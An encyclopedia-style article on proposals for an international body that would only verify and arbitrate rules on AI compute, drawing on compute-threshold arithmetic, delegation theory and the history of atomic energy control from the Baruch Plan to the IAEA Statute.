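# International bodies for AI compute limited to verification and arbitration

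## What a body limited to verification and arbitration may do

A proposed kind of international body, limited to verification and arbitration, could inspect the compute behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and settle disputes about it, but could not own, license or run any of it. Compute here means the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, and the data centres that hold them. The idea borrows from the control of atomic energy, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check nuclear plants that belong to states and companies.

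Suppose two rival states agree to limit the size of each training run, the long computation that produces a model from data, on their territory. Each has reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating, because a state that keeps the limit alone falls behind. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains this problem with a one-sided slowdown. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the concern that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same.

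The two states hand verification to a third party, whose inspectors count chips, read records and visit sites. Verification means gathering and checking evidence on whether a state keeps an agreed rule. Suppose the inspectors find that one state trained a model to just under the limit, waited three months, and then trained it further, so that the two rounds together pass the limit. The states agree on these facts but disagree about whether the agreed limit applies to each round or to all of a model's training. Inspection cannot settle that question, so they need arbitration, a binding decision on a dispute by judges whom the parties select under a procedure they accepted in advance.

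### Why compute is the object of control

The "set size" in such an agreement would be a number of FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of operations in it:

total FLOP ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in real use × seconds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, 30,000 H100s would reach an illustrative threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days, while 750 would take more than ten years.

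Governments also limit a site's computing capacity. According to UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, the US administration was preparing an export rule for foreign data centres that can supply more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of computing power. That is roughly 750 H100s. A capacity limit applies to how fast a site can compute, while a training cap applies to the total computation, which also depends on time. An inspector can multiply the number of chips by their top speed and the running time to get the most computation a site can have done. If that maximum is below the cap, the site cannot have exceeded it. For the 30,000 chips above, the maximum after 96 days is about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well over the cap, but the actual run may have stayed below it. To find out, the inspector needs evidence about the workload,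 the computing job that the chips were running.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for states to limit chips rather than the models themselves. Frontier AI requires compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical and hard to hide, whereas code and data are easy to copy. A government can withhold chips from someone, but not a published algorithm. Compute comes in measurable units. Few firms control it, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Inspecting a model directly to establish what it is and does is much less promising, because the available techniques cannot reliably prove such things to an outside party.

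A limited body would only monitor the chips that states allow one another to have. The power to withhold chips belongs to governments, which already use it. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times.

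Tracking compute is an imperfect way to monitor AI development. Smugglers can divert chips before they reach a declared site (a facility that a state has reported to the body), and a developer can rent capacity in a country outside the agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board raised both problems. It also warned that even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal other strategic information, so a state that complies with the cap may still resist inspection.

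Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide verification into two tasks: showing that a state's declared uses of compute are what it claims, and showing that no large undeclared uses exist. They also caution that proving a model took fewer operations than any given cap does not establish that the cap was set at the right level for the danger.

### Five powers

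In law, an agreement to cap training runs is a commitment about a state's own conduct, while an agreement to set up a body is a delegation. As the law professor Curtis Bradley and the political scientist Judith Kelley define the term, states delegate when at least two of them grant an international body the power to decide something or to act. *The Concept of International Delegation* (2008) sorts such grants into eight types: legislative, adjudicative, regulatory, monitoring and enforcement, agenda-setting, research and advice, policy implementation, and redelegation (passing authority on to someone else). It treats monitoring and enforcement as a single type, but for AI compute it is better to separate them, because a limited body can monitor but not enforce. Five powers then cover most of what matters.

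| Power | What it would mean under the training cap | Does a limited body have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gather facts | Counting chips, reading records, visiting sites | Yes |
| Judge disputes | Deciding whether two rounds of training make one run | Yes, for states that accepted this in advance |
| Make rules | Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Own or license facilities | Running a data centre, or deciding who may build one | No |
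| Punish | Fining a state or cutting off its supply of chips | No |

What the body lacks, apart from punishment, is administrative authority: the power to own, operate, license, allocate or set binding rules for facilities.

The body's powers are ordinary. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a large data set drawn from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that almost half of all international agreements delegate some function, most often the settling of disputes. States often delegate this to an existing arbitration tribunal or court. They are more likely to do so when there are many dissimilar parties, or when enforcement is a problem and the facts are uncertain. A cap on AI training would involve at least enforcement problems and uncertain facts.

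The body can also consist of several organs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an example from Bradley and Kelley, has a technical secretariat, an executive council of some member states, and a conference of all of them. An arbitral tribunal may exist for only one case. It matters a great deal which organ makes a non-compliance finding, the formal conclusion that a state has broken its obligations. Inspectors writing a report and governments casting votes may both act in the organisation's name, but the governments also have allies and trade to consider.

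Some tasks, such as updating the technical rules, are borderline. A cap that made sense one year may be too high the next, once better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation, and the body's own experts are the obvious people to revise it. They are still gathering facts if the treaty contains a formula and they only supply the measurements, but they are making rules if they choose the new number and it binds the states. Alternatively, the experts could propose a number and the states could vote on it, which in Bradley and Kelley's terms would be agenda-setting or advice, not legislation.

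Approving a facility's design is harder to classify as verification or licensing. Inspectors would like to see a data centre's plans before construction so that they can say where meters and cameras must go. A workable test is whether the state may lawfully build if the inspectors object. If it may, the review is part of verification; otherwise the body is licensing data centres, whatever the treaty calls it. Reporting requirements for training runs can also turn into licensing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board described a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and companies that rent out compute check for the notification before they grant access. The board noted that this could enable a licensing system for developers.

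Hardware can also blur the line between verification and enforcement. A device that reports what a chip is doing verifies its use, but some designs could also stop the chip from doing it. Baker and colleagues urge caution about mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. A body with sole control of such a mechanism would be able to punish, even if its founders had formally withheld that power.

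Such a body may also certify states. Robert Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an article in *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI, and proposes a standard-setting organisation instead. According to a Bulgarian summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, the organisation would write safety standards for states to put into law, certify the states that comply, and encourage trade in AI technology only among them. It would not send international inspectors into companies. One model is the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body that the G7 set up in 1989. It puts states that fall short on grey and black lists, and banks then stop doing business with them.

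A certificate is a judgment about facts, but its effect depends on the consequences others attach to it. Where trade depends on certification, refusing a certificate works much like a penalty, even though the body itself imposes none. Trager's organisation would fall outside the limited design in any case, because it writes the standards and leaves inspection to national regulators.

### Sovereignty and consent

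Sovereignty is a state's legal authority over its territory, so foreign officials have no general right to enter a data centre in another country. Under international law, a state can use that authority to agree by treaty to admit inspectors or obey a tribunal. Inspections it has agreed to therefore don't violate its sovereignty.

The classic statement comes from the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court in The Hague. In March 1921 an English steamship chartered by a French company arrived at the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Poland and Russia had been at war, and Germany's neutrality orders forbade the transit of arms to either, so the canal's traffic director turned the ship away. It lost eleven days waiting and two more on the detour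 past Denmark. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued under a clause in the same treaty that let any interested power go to court over the canal.

Germany lost. The judges accepted that the treaty restricted how Germany could exercise its sovereign rights over the canal, and said this was a reason to read the clause narrowly where its meaning was in doubt. But they refused to call the restriction an abandonment of sovereignty, because in their view the right to make such commitments is itself an attribute of sovereignty.

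Germany had signed that treaty as a defeated power and almost certainly disliked it, so the case helps separate two complaints that governments tend to confuse. The first is that a body has breached the state's sovereignty in law, for instance because inspectors entered without consent, or demanded to see a model's code under a treaty that only lets them count chips. Lawyers describe a body that exceeds its grant of authority as acting *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. The second complaint is that the state has lost some freedom it would rather have kept. This is a political objection, and it applies to nearly every worthwhile treaty.

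The political objection still has force, because a state that dislikes the bargain can stay out of it. President Donald Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. A body formed without the United States would not infringe American sovereignty, but it would have no right to inspect data centres on American soil.

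### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no international body has a mandate to verify compliance with rules on AI compute and arbitrate disputes over them. The closest governments have come to a plan is a joint statement of 22 September, in which leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The proposed body would go beyond verification and arbitration, since it would also set standards.

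The UN has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which is an inspectorate. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* describes them as ways to build shared evidence and include every country in the discussion. The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, before the next Dialogue in May 2027, and it is not yet settled who would have the power to enforce any rules, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

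The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed at their September summit on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the two presidents reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Neither arrangement gives anyone a right to check anything. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on slowing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that democratic governments must take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

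Whether a limited body would be worth having comes down to two questions: can it find out, and does anything follow when it does?

Specialists are cautiously optimistic about verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes, under pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics, that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if states make a serious effort. The tools are not ready yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, estimates in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board differ on whether hardware could check compute between rival states, with views ranging from feasible in two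 years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

A state may also refuse access. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make refusal itself a violation, and that other states may presume the worst, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This helps with detecting breaches but does not force the state to grant access, and a body without the power to punish has to leave the next step to governments. Between the two rivals, the most likely consequence of a proven breach may be that the other state also stops keeping the cap.

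## 1946 to 1948: international ownership or inspection of national plants

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada, to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons and keep atomic energy peaceful. The United States wanted an international agency to own and run the dangerous plants. The Soviet Union wanted every state to keep its own plants, and from 1947 it offered to let inspectors into them. After almost two years, the Commission admitted in the *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) that it had reached an impasse and could not prepare a draft treaty.

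### Why the Americans distrusted inspection

The American plan came from five consultants to the State Department. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was its best-known scientist, and the other three came from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The group advised a committee led by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, so its report became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

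Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by looking for a way to make inspection work, but unanimously concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that a ban on atomic weapons policed only by inspectors offered "no prospect of security".

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 started from the fact that weapons and power programmes share many of the same steps. Both need uranium, and a reactor built to produce heat also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If states may do all of this as long as they promise not to make bombs, an inspector who finds a reactor full of plutonium has found nothing illegal and has to work out what the owner intends to do with it.

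That would take an enormous effort. The consultants thought that every stage from the mine to the weapon needed some control, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. The inspectors would have to know a plant as well as its operators did. They would also have to keep up with new methods in a young science, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. An agency that only inspected would fall behind on those methods.

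The consultants also doubted that capable people would become inspectors. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the uranium-235 needed for bombs, would require 300 of them. Inspectors would question employees of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and perhaps even students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else. This part of their argument was a prediction, since there was no atomic inspectorate to learn from.

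The reason they stressed most was rivalry between states. If every state may build up an atomic industry, each will fear that the others are preparing to make bombs, and that fear gives it a motive for secret work. Inspection would add to the friction, because each visit openly casts doubt on the host's good faith. Sooner or later some official would obstruct, threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it.

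### What an international owner would change

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all dangerous work itself. They called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning these into weapons. Only the Authority would be allowed to mine and refine uranium, separate uranium-235, run the reactors that make plutonium, or do research on atomic explosives.

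States and companies would keep the rest. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and, under licence, run research reactors and certain power reactors. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which contained an additive that had to be removed in a complex plant before the fuel could be used in a bomb. The consultants estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. They admitted that new techniques could shift the line between safe and dangerous work, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

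Ownership was supposed to make inspection much easier. A rule that restricted only the purpose of mining would require inspectors to prove that a lawful mine served an unlawful end. But if only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called such a violation a "red light", and they wanted it to be visible early enough for other states to respond.

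This signal comes from the ban on national mines, though, so a treaty that banned all uranium mining would produce it without an international owner. The consultants considered suppressing the whole field but rejected the idea, because they thought the effort would overwhelm the inspectors and they wanted the benefits in power, medicine and research. They also thought that only an agency doing the work itself would have the staff and knowledge to recognise a new danger.

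Their method relied on uranium being indispensable for a bomb, found in high concentrations in relatively few places, and of little other commercial use at the time. AI developers similarly depend on advanced chips, but these chips also have ordinary commercial uses all over the world, so finding many of them proves very little unless states have banned or capped them. Some AI proposals since 2023 have returned to licences or bans, while a body that only verifies how chips are used has the harder job that the consultants wanted to avoid.

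The Authority would still need to look for secret work. Its geologists would have a right to survey any region for uranium. The consultants suggested that if the Authority suspected a factory or laboratory it had no normal right to enter, it should present its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the judges found the reasons adequate, they might ask the state to admit the inspectors. The consultants thought this intruded little enough on sovereignty to be practical, but granted that it raised "a host of questions". This was the closest the plans of these years came to arbitration, although the judges would only have made a request.

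The Authority would have no significant army. The consultants expected that if a state seized the plants on its territory, other states would be safe because the Authority would have put similar plants on theirs. Because the consultants relied on early warning and a balance between the powers, they said less about punishment than Bernard Baruch, who presented their plan to the UN.

### Baruch and the veto

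President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, as the American delegate. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946) said that terror had never stopped people from using a weapon. He kept the proposed international authority and added a demand that violators be punished.

Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto a penalty. Baruch wanted to remove this veto in atomic matters. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, an Australian document, records Baruch's explanation that punishment lay at "the very heart" of the security system, and that no veto should protect a state that broke its promise. Many delegates privately called his proposal "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

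The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the UN, and it could expect to lose almost any vote in the Commission. Bertrand Goldschmidt, the scientific adviser to the French delegation, counted nine members who leaned towards the Americans and only Poland on the Soviet side. His 1986 memoir, *A forerunner of the NPT?*, describes the veto clause as the part of Baruch's plan that the Soviet Union found most unacceptable, and the only part Baruch had thought of himself.

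The clause may not have achieved much. Without the veto, a majority could have lawfully ordered action against the Soviet Union, but someone would still have had to carry it out against one of the world's two strongest military powers. Baruch's demand also did not distinguish between an accused state's power to block a penalty and its power to block a finding that it deserves one. A body that has no power to punish can still do its work if the accused state can block penalties, but not if that state can block the body's findings.

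The Commission adopted the principles of the American plan on 30 December 1946 by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Baruch had insisted on the vote and resigned soon afterwards. Between March and September 1947, Western diplomats and scientists worked the principles out in detail as the "majority plan". Their agency would have had these powers:

- It would own all uranium from the moment it left the ground, and all the plutonium and uranium-235 made from it. The delegates spent many sessions on whether it should also own ore still in the ground, and decided to leave that to the states.
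- It would own and manage every plant that could readily make bomb material, and license the less dangerous ones.
- It would set quotas for uranium mining in each country, and for other steps in the production of nuclear fuel and power.
- It would lead research in the field, and could even study how to make explosive devices.
- It would have wide rights of inspection to search for secret mines and plants anywhere in the world.

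The plan called for almost every form of administrative authority. Goldschmidt recalled that the Western experts believed in it more firmly than most of their governments did. The Americans never considered carrying it out without the Soviet Union, so by his account they knew the drafting was unrealistic.

### The Soviet proposals of 1946 and 1947

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made his first proposal on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed a convention of unlimited duration, open to all states. Its members would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and storing them, and to destroy existing stocks within three months. Within six months, each member would also pass laws setting severe penalties for violations, which would count as crimes against humanity.

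The convention had no international inspectors. Each state would have policed itself, so a government that secretly broke the ban would have had to prosecute itself. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time, about half a dozen, and Goldschmidt considered the proposal equivalent to American disarmament with nothing in return. Gromyko had also suggested a committee to work out sanctions, and later complained that the Americans refused it.

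On 11 June 1947 he went further and proposed a second convention. It would create an International Control Commission within the framework of the Security Council, with the same member states as the Atomic Energy Commission and an internationally recruited staff of inspectors. The inspectors would periodically inspect uranium mines and the plants that produced atomic materials or energy. They could enter any such facility and any store of these materials, weigh and analyse the materials, and compare the stocks with the accounts. They could also demand data and explanations from governments. They could study how a plant worked, but only as far as needed to check how it used its materials. If they suspected a violation of the weapons ban, they could carry out a special investigation.

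After that, the Control Commission could only make recommendations. It could advise governments on the production and use of atomic materials and propose measures against violators to the Security Council, where the veto still applied.

| | Majority plan, 1947 | Soviet plan, June 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of dangerous plants and materials | The international agency | The states |
| Uranium mining | Quotas set by the agency | Inspection and recommendations |
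| Less dangerous plants | Licences from the agency | Periodic inspection |
| Secret sites | Worldwide search by the agency | Special investigation on suspicion |
| Punishment | No veto to protect the violator, as Baruch had demanded | Security Council, with the veto |

The Soviet plan comes close to verification in the sense used for AI compute, with some exceptions. One is a clause that let the Control Commission "prescribe" rules for the technological control of plants, though the text did not define how far this power extended. The Commission could also run its own laboratories so that its staff would keep up with the science. This partly addressed the consultants' worry about ignorant inspectors.

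The plan did not provide for arbitration. A state that disputed the inspectors' conclusions had no court or panel to turn to, and neither did its accusers. The Control Commission was made up of governments and would write its own rules of procedure, so the plan did not specify whether a majority could declare a violation over the accused state's objection.

### When inspection becomes management

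Western delegates asked how often the inspectors would come, and the British sent a written list of questions. The Soviets replied that visits would take place at various intervals. Their plan excluded continuous inspection because, in the Soviet view, it "would cease to be inspection and become supervision and management".

This partly confuses an inspector's presence with control over the plant. An inspector who stays in a plant all year to read the meters and report the readings gives no orders. Inspectors begin to manage a plant when the operator needs their permission to keep working. An inspector who visits twice a year and can shut the plant down has more control over it than a permanent inspector who cannot.

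But the Soviet worry had some basis in practice, which the American consultants had described. Three hundred people who know a factory as well as its operators, and who question its staff every day, will affect how it runs even if they have no formal authority. Both sides saw that intensive inspection and management were hard to separate. The Americans concluded that the international agency might as well run the plants, and the Soviet Union concluded that inspectors should visit only from time to time.

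Secrecy was another reason for Moscow's position. Goldschmidt explained that the Soviet Union relied on hiding its military and industrial sites as a defence against American atomic attack. Any inspection would have revealed some of these sites, but permanent foreign staff would have learned far more.

Gromyko argued in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) that international ownership, management and licensing were incompatible with sovereignty, and that the Soviet plan gave effective control without infringing it. He believed that American industrialists and financiers would dominate the agency and use it to interfere in other economies, and said that the Soviet Union would not place any branch of its economy under foreign control.

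This objection was only political by the reasoning of the *Wimbledon* judges, but it was serious. Atomic power then looked like a possible foundation of future industry. A foreign majority that licensed reactors could have held back a country's development without breaking the treaty, whereas inspectors who could only make recommendations had no comparable power.

### The case against the Soviet plan

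The working committee of the Atomic Energy Commission voted 9 to 2 on 5 April 1948 to stop discussing the Soviet proposals, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine against. The resolution said the proposals ignored existing technical knowledge and gave no adequate basis for control, according to *Soviet Atomic Control Plan Is Rejected*, a New Zealand press report in Papers Past. Britain, Canada, China and France had prepared a joint statement of the reasons, and Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, told the House of Commons that the American delegate fully supported it (Hansard, 1948). Goldschmidt, who worked on the statement for France, quotes three objections from it.

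The first objection was that the scheme would not prevent the diversion of atomic material. An operator could remove plutonium just after one visit and have until the next to hide the loss. Inspectors who weighed the stocks and checked the accounts might well discover a large theft, but not right away. Whether they would discover it soon enough depends on how long it takes to turn the stolen material into a bomb, so the objection was strong against infrequent visits to plants that held pure bomb material. But the majority's own plan could not prevent diversion either, since the American consultants accepted that a state could seize the plants on its soil.

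According to the statement, there was also no effective means of detecting secret plants. Gromyko replied in the UN Security Council that the special investigations were there for exactly this, and that inspectors could hardly go "gallivanting" around a foreign country for no reason. Requiring a reason is a reasonable safeguard against harassment, but it leaves open where the inspectors would get their suspicions. They could find gaps in the accounts of known mines, but those accounts would not reveal a mine that nobody had reported. The text did not specify whether an accusation by another state would be enough to start an investigation. The clearest advantage of the majority's agency was that it could search without an accusation.

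The last objection was that the plan had no provision for prompt and effective enforcement. This was true, because the Control Commission depended on the Security Council, and any of the five permanent members could veto the Council's action. The majority plan would have been stronger against a small state, but its advantage would have been much smaller against the Soviet Union or the United States, for the reasons that made Baruch's clause doubtful.

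Technical knowledge did not settle the matter as clearly as the resolution implied. The Commission's scientific committee had reported in 1946 that control was technically feasible. Gromyko pointed out that the committee had not compared the two plans and had worked from abstract examples, without data on atomic production. He therefore cited the report in support of the Soviet plan as readily as the Americans cited it for theirs.

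### Disarmament first or control first

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about timing, which would have been a problem for even a perfect inspection scheme. The Soviet Union insisted that the ban on atomic weapons be signed and in force before states concluded the convention on inspection. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that each American step was to follow a completed stage of international control.

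Gromyko argued that states had to decide what was forbidden before they could send anyone to check. He compared the ban to other treaties, which states conclude even though someone may break them. In response, the joint statement called it "completely unrealistic" to expect a state to renounce the bomb without assurance that nobody else would make it.

The United States had to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union the secrecy of its territory, which explains the deadlock better than these arguments do. The American consultants wanted the Authority to take control of raw materials first, which meant sending foreign geologists into the Soviet Union, and to deal with weapons last. Under the Soviet timetable, the United States would destroy its bombs within three months, possibly before any inspector had entered the Soviet Union. Both concessions were hard to reverse, because the Soviet Union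 could not make its rival forget where its plants were, and the United States would need time to build new bombs.

Gromyko compromised on one part of the schedule. He had proposed that inspection of all plants making nuclear fuel start as soon as the control convention came into force, but he accepted other delegates' requests to set up the control agency first and to begin inspecting mines and plants at the same time. The Americans said it was too early to discuss dates. Gromyko took this as proof that they wanted control of other countries' uranium but not of their own factories. He exaggerated, since the American plan would eventually have transferred those factories to the Authority, but the Americans had left the timing open.

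With the talks failing, the US State Department (1948) told its delegates in June 1948 what to do if the Soviet Union vetoed approval of the Commission's reports. Another member should move to send the reports to the General Assembly, and the United States should call this a procedural matter, to which no veto applied. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, recounts that the talks dragged on until November 1949. The Soviet Union had by then tested its own bomb.

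### Goldschmidt's second thoughts

The Soviet plan intrigued Goldschmidt from the start. The day after Gromyko presented it, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chances of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He nevertheless helped write the statement rejecting the plan. Almost forty years later, having chaired the IAEA's governing board, he wondered whether the majority had missed a unique chance.

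The IAEA's safeguards, a system of records, measurements and inspections, leave nuclear plants in national hands, as the Soviet plan would have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required states that renounced the bomb to accept these inspections. By February 1986, 127 states had joined, doing what the joint statement had called completely unrealistic. Goldschmidt noted that the Soviet plan also covered uranium mines, which the later system exempted at the request of Western producers. He still thought international management was the better safeguard, but concluded that he and his colleagues had lost a good arrangement by insisting on a better one.

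The comparison is strong on the design of the inspectorate but weaker on the politics. The 127 states gave up a weapon that most of them were unlikely to build soon, and the NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep theirs. In 1948 the majority had to decide whether periodic inspection was good enough to disarm one great power while trusting another. The NPT's success doesn't show whether it was, because the treaty never required either superpower to rely on such inspections for its security.

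Goldschmidt did not believe that either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948. He thought advanced negotiations might at best have led to a treaty that left two states with small arsenals before the hydrogen bomb arrived. He also suspected that the Soviet leaders had made their offer knowing that the demand for disarmament first would make it fail. Soviet documents are compatible with that suspicion. The University of Maryland's archive collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* shows that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable.

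Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946, a year before the better Soviet offer. They call the failure overdetermined because mistrust, conflicting interests around the world and incompatible expectations would each have made agreement difficult. If so, a better inspection clause would probably not have saved the talks.

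Zaidi and Dafoe drew nine lessons from the episode for controlling AI. A radical plan can become official policy when people fear a technology enough. Hard-headed defenders of national power may back it, but some of that support will be cynical and it may not last. Technical experts can shape a proposal and still be politically naive. Secrecy hinders the process throughout, and governments mostly act without a clear plan. A state that tries to cooperate also risks serious strategic and technological losses if the attempt fails.

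Zaidi and Dafoe warn against carrying the analogy between nuclear technology and AI too far. In the 1940s states owned and paid for nuclear technology, while private companies develop most AI. Atomic energy had almost no economic role yet, so controlling it would have disrupted little. Nuclear tests and supply chains are easier to monitor than AI, and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the bomb could do. A state that can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop bringing an advantage. Most of these differences make agreement on AI harder. However, they judged that relations between the great powers were less zero-sum in 2021 than in 1946 and that each side knew more about the other, which would make agreement easier.

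## 1953 to 1968: the IAEA Statute and the first safeguards

President Dwight Eisenhower revived the idea of an international atomic agency on 8 December 1953, in a speech to the UN General Assembly known as "Atoms for Peace". He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to donate fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, to a common stockpile. A new agency would look after the stockpile and supply material from it to states for research or power generation. Eisenhower did not mention safeguards, but he hoped the donations would limit the Soviet arsenal, according to *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, Davenport's (2022) review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA.

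Eisenhower's 1953 proposal called for an international agency that would own a store of nuclear fuel. This was a much smaller role than in the American plan of 1946, which would have given an agency ownership of every dangerous nuclear plant in the world. Negotiators soon abandoned most of the plan for the fuel store.

### From a fuel bank to a bargain

The Soviet Union at first dismissed the proposal, according to David Fischer's history of the IAEA. Molotov protested to John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, that it would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. Dulles was sceptical, and the American diplomat Gerard Smith had to explain to him that Molotov was better informed. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop this spread, the Americans could say only that "ways could be found".

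In November 1954, with Soviet participation in doubt, the American ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge told the General Assembly that the agency might do better as a clearing house for requests than as a custodian of fissile material. The United States, Britain, France and Canada then drafted a statute with four other uranium producers. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, and 81 countries approved the text in 1956.

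Under the new arrangement, a state could ask the agency for fuel, a reactor or other help. In return it promised not to use the help for any military purpose and let inspectors check. The inspectors would look only at what the state had received and what it made with that help. Fischer notes that membership by itself created only one legal obligation, to pay a share of the agency's costs.

A bargain like this depends on states wanting the help and not finding it elsewhere on easier terms. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, and under most of them the IAEA was expected to take over the inspections later. The Soviet Union required no inspections, but its customers had to promise peaceful use and return their used fuel. The return requirement was a significant restriction, because a state that has sent back its used fuel can no longer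 extract the plutonium the reactor produced in it.

### What Article XII allows

Article III of the Statute of the IAEA lets the agency apply safeguards to any help that it provides or arranges. It may also apply them to a deal between other states if the parties ask, or to a state's own nuclear activities if that state asks. Article XII lists what the agency may do once safeguards apply:

- examine the design of equipment and plants, and approve it only to make sure that it will not serve a military purpose, meets health and safety standards and allows effective safeguards;
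- require operating records that account for the material;
- call for progress reports;
- send inspectors, after consulting the state, with access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items.

The host may send escorts with the inspectors as long as they cause no delay. The right of access is broadly worded, but it extends only to what the inspectors need to account for the safeguarded material and check the state's promises about it. Inspectors had no right to visit a second reactor that a state had built with its own equipment and uranium. Stieff Research and Development's *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, a 1977 consultants' study for the US Congress, points out that the Statute does not deal with finding secret plants. The consultants believed that the founders left this out on purpose, since intelligence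 work by an international agency would have infringed sovereignty unacceptably. In many cases, hiding a plant was also lawful, because the state had promised nothing about its own plants.

If inspectors find that a state has broken its promise, the Statute prescribes these steps:

1. The inspectors report the non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of member governments.
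2. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it at once.
3. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. If the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the Board may cut or suspend help from the agency or from any member, and call for the return of materials and equipment.

The General Conference, in which every member has a seat, may also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it.

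Unlike Baruch's proposal, the Statute separates findings from penalties. Each Board member has one vote and a simple majority decides on non-compliance, so no state can veto a finding against itself. The permanent members of the Security Council can still veto the Council's response to a finding.

Governments still make the finding by vote. According to *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* (Willrich, 1966), the five most advanced nuclear states (Canada, France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union) had what amounted to permanent seats on the Board. A state that disagreed with the inspectors could send the Board its own report. Judges had a role only under the disputes clauses in the Statute and in individual agreements.

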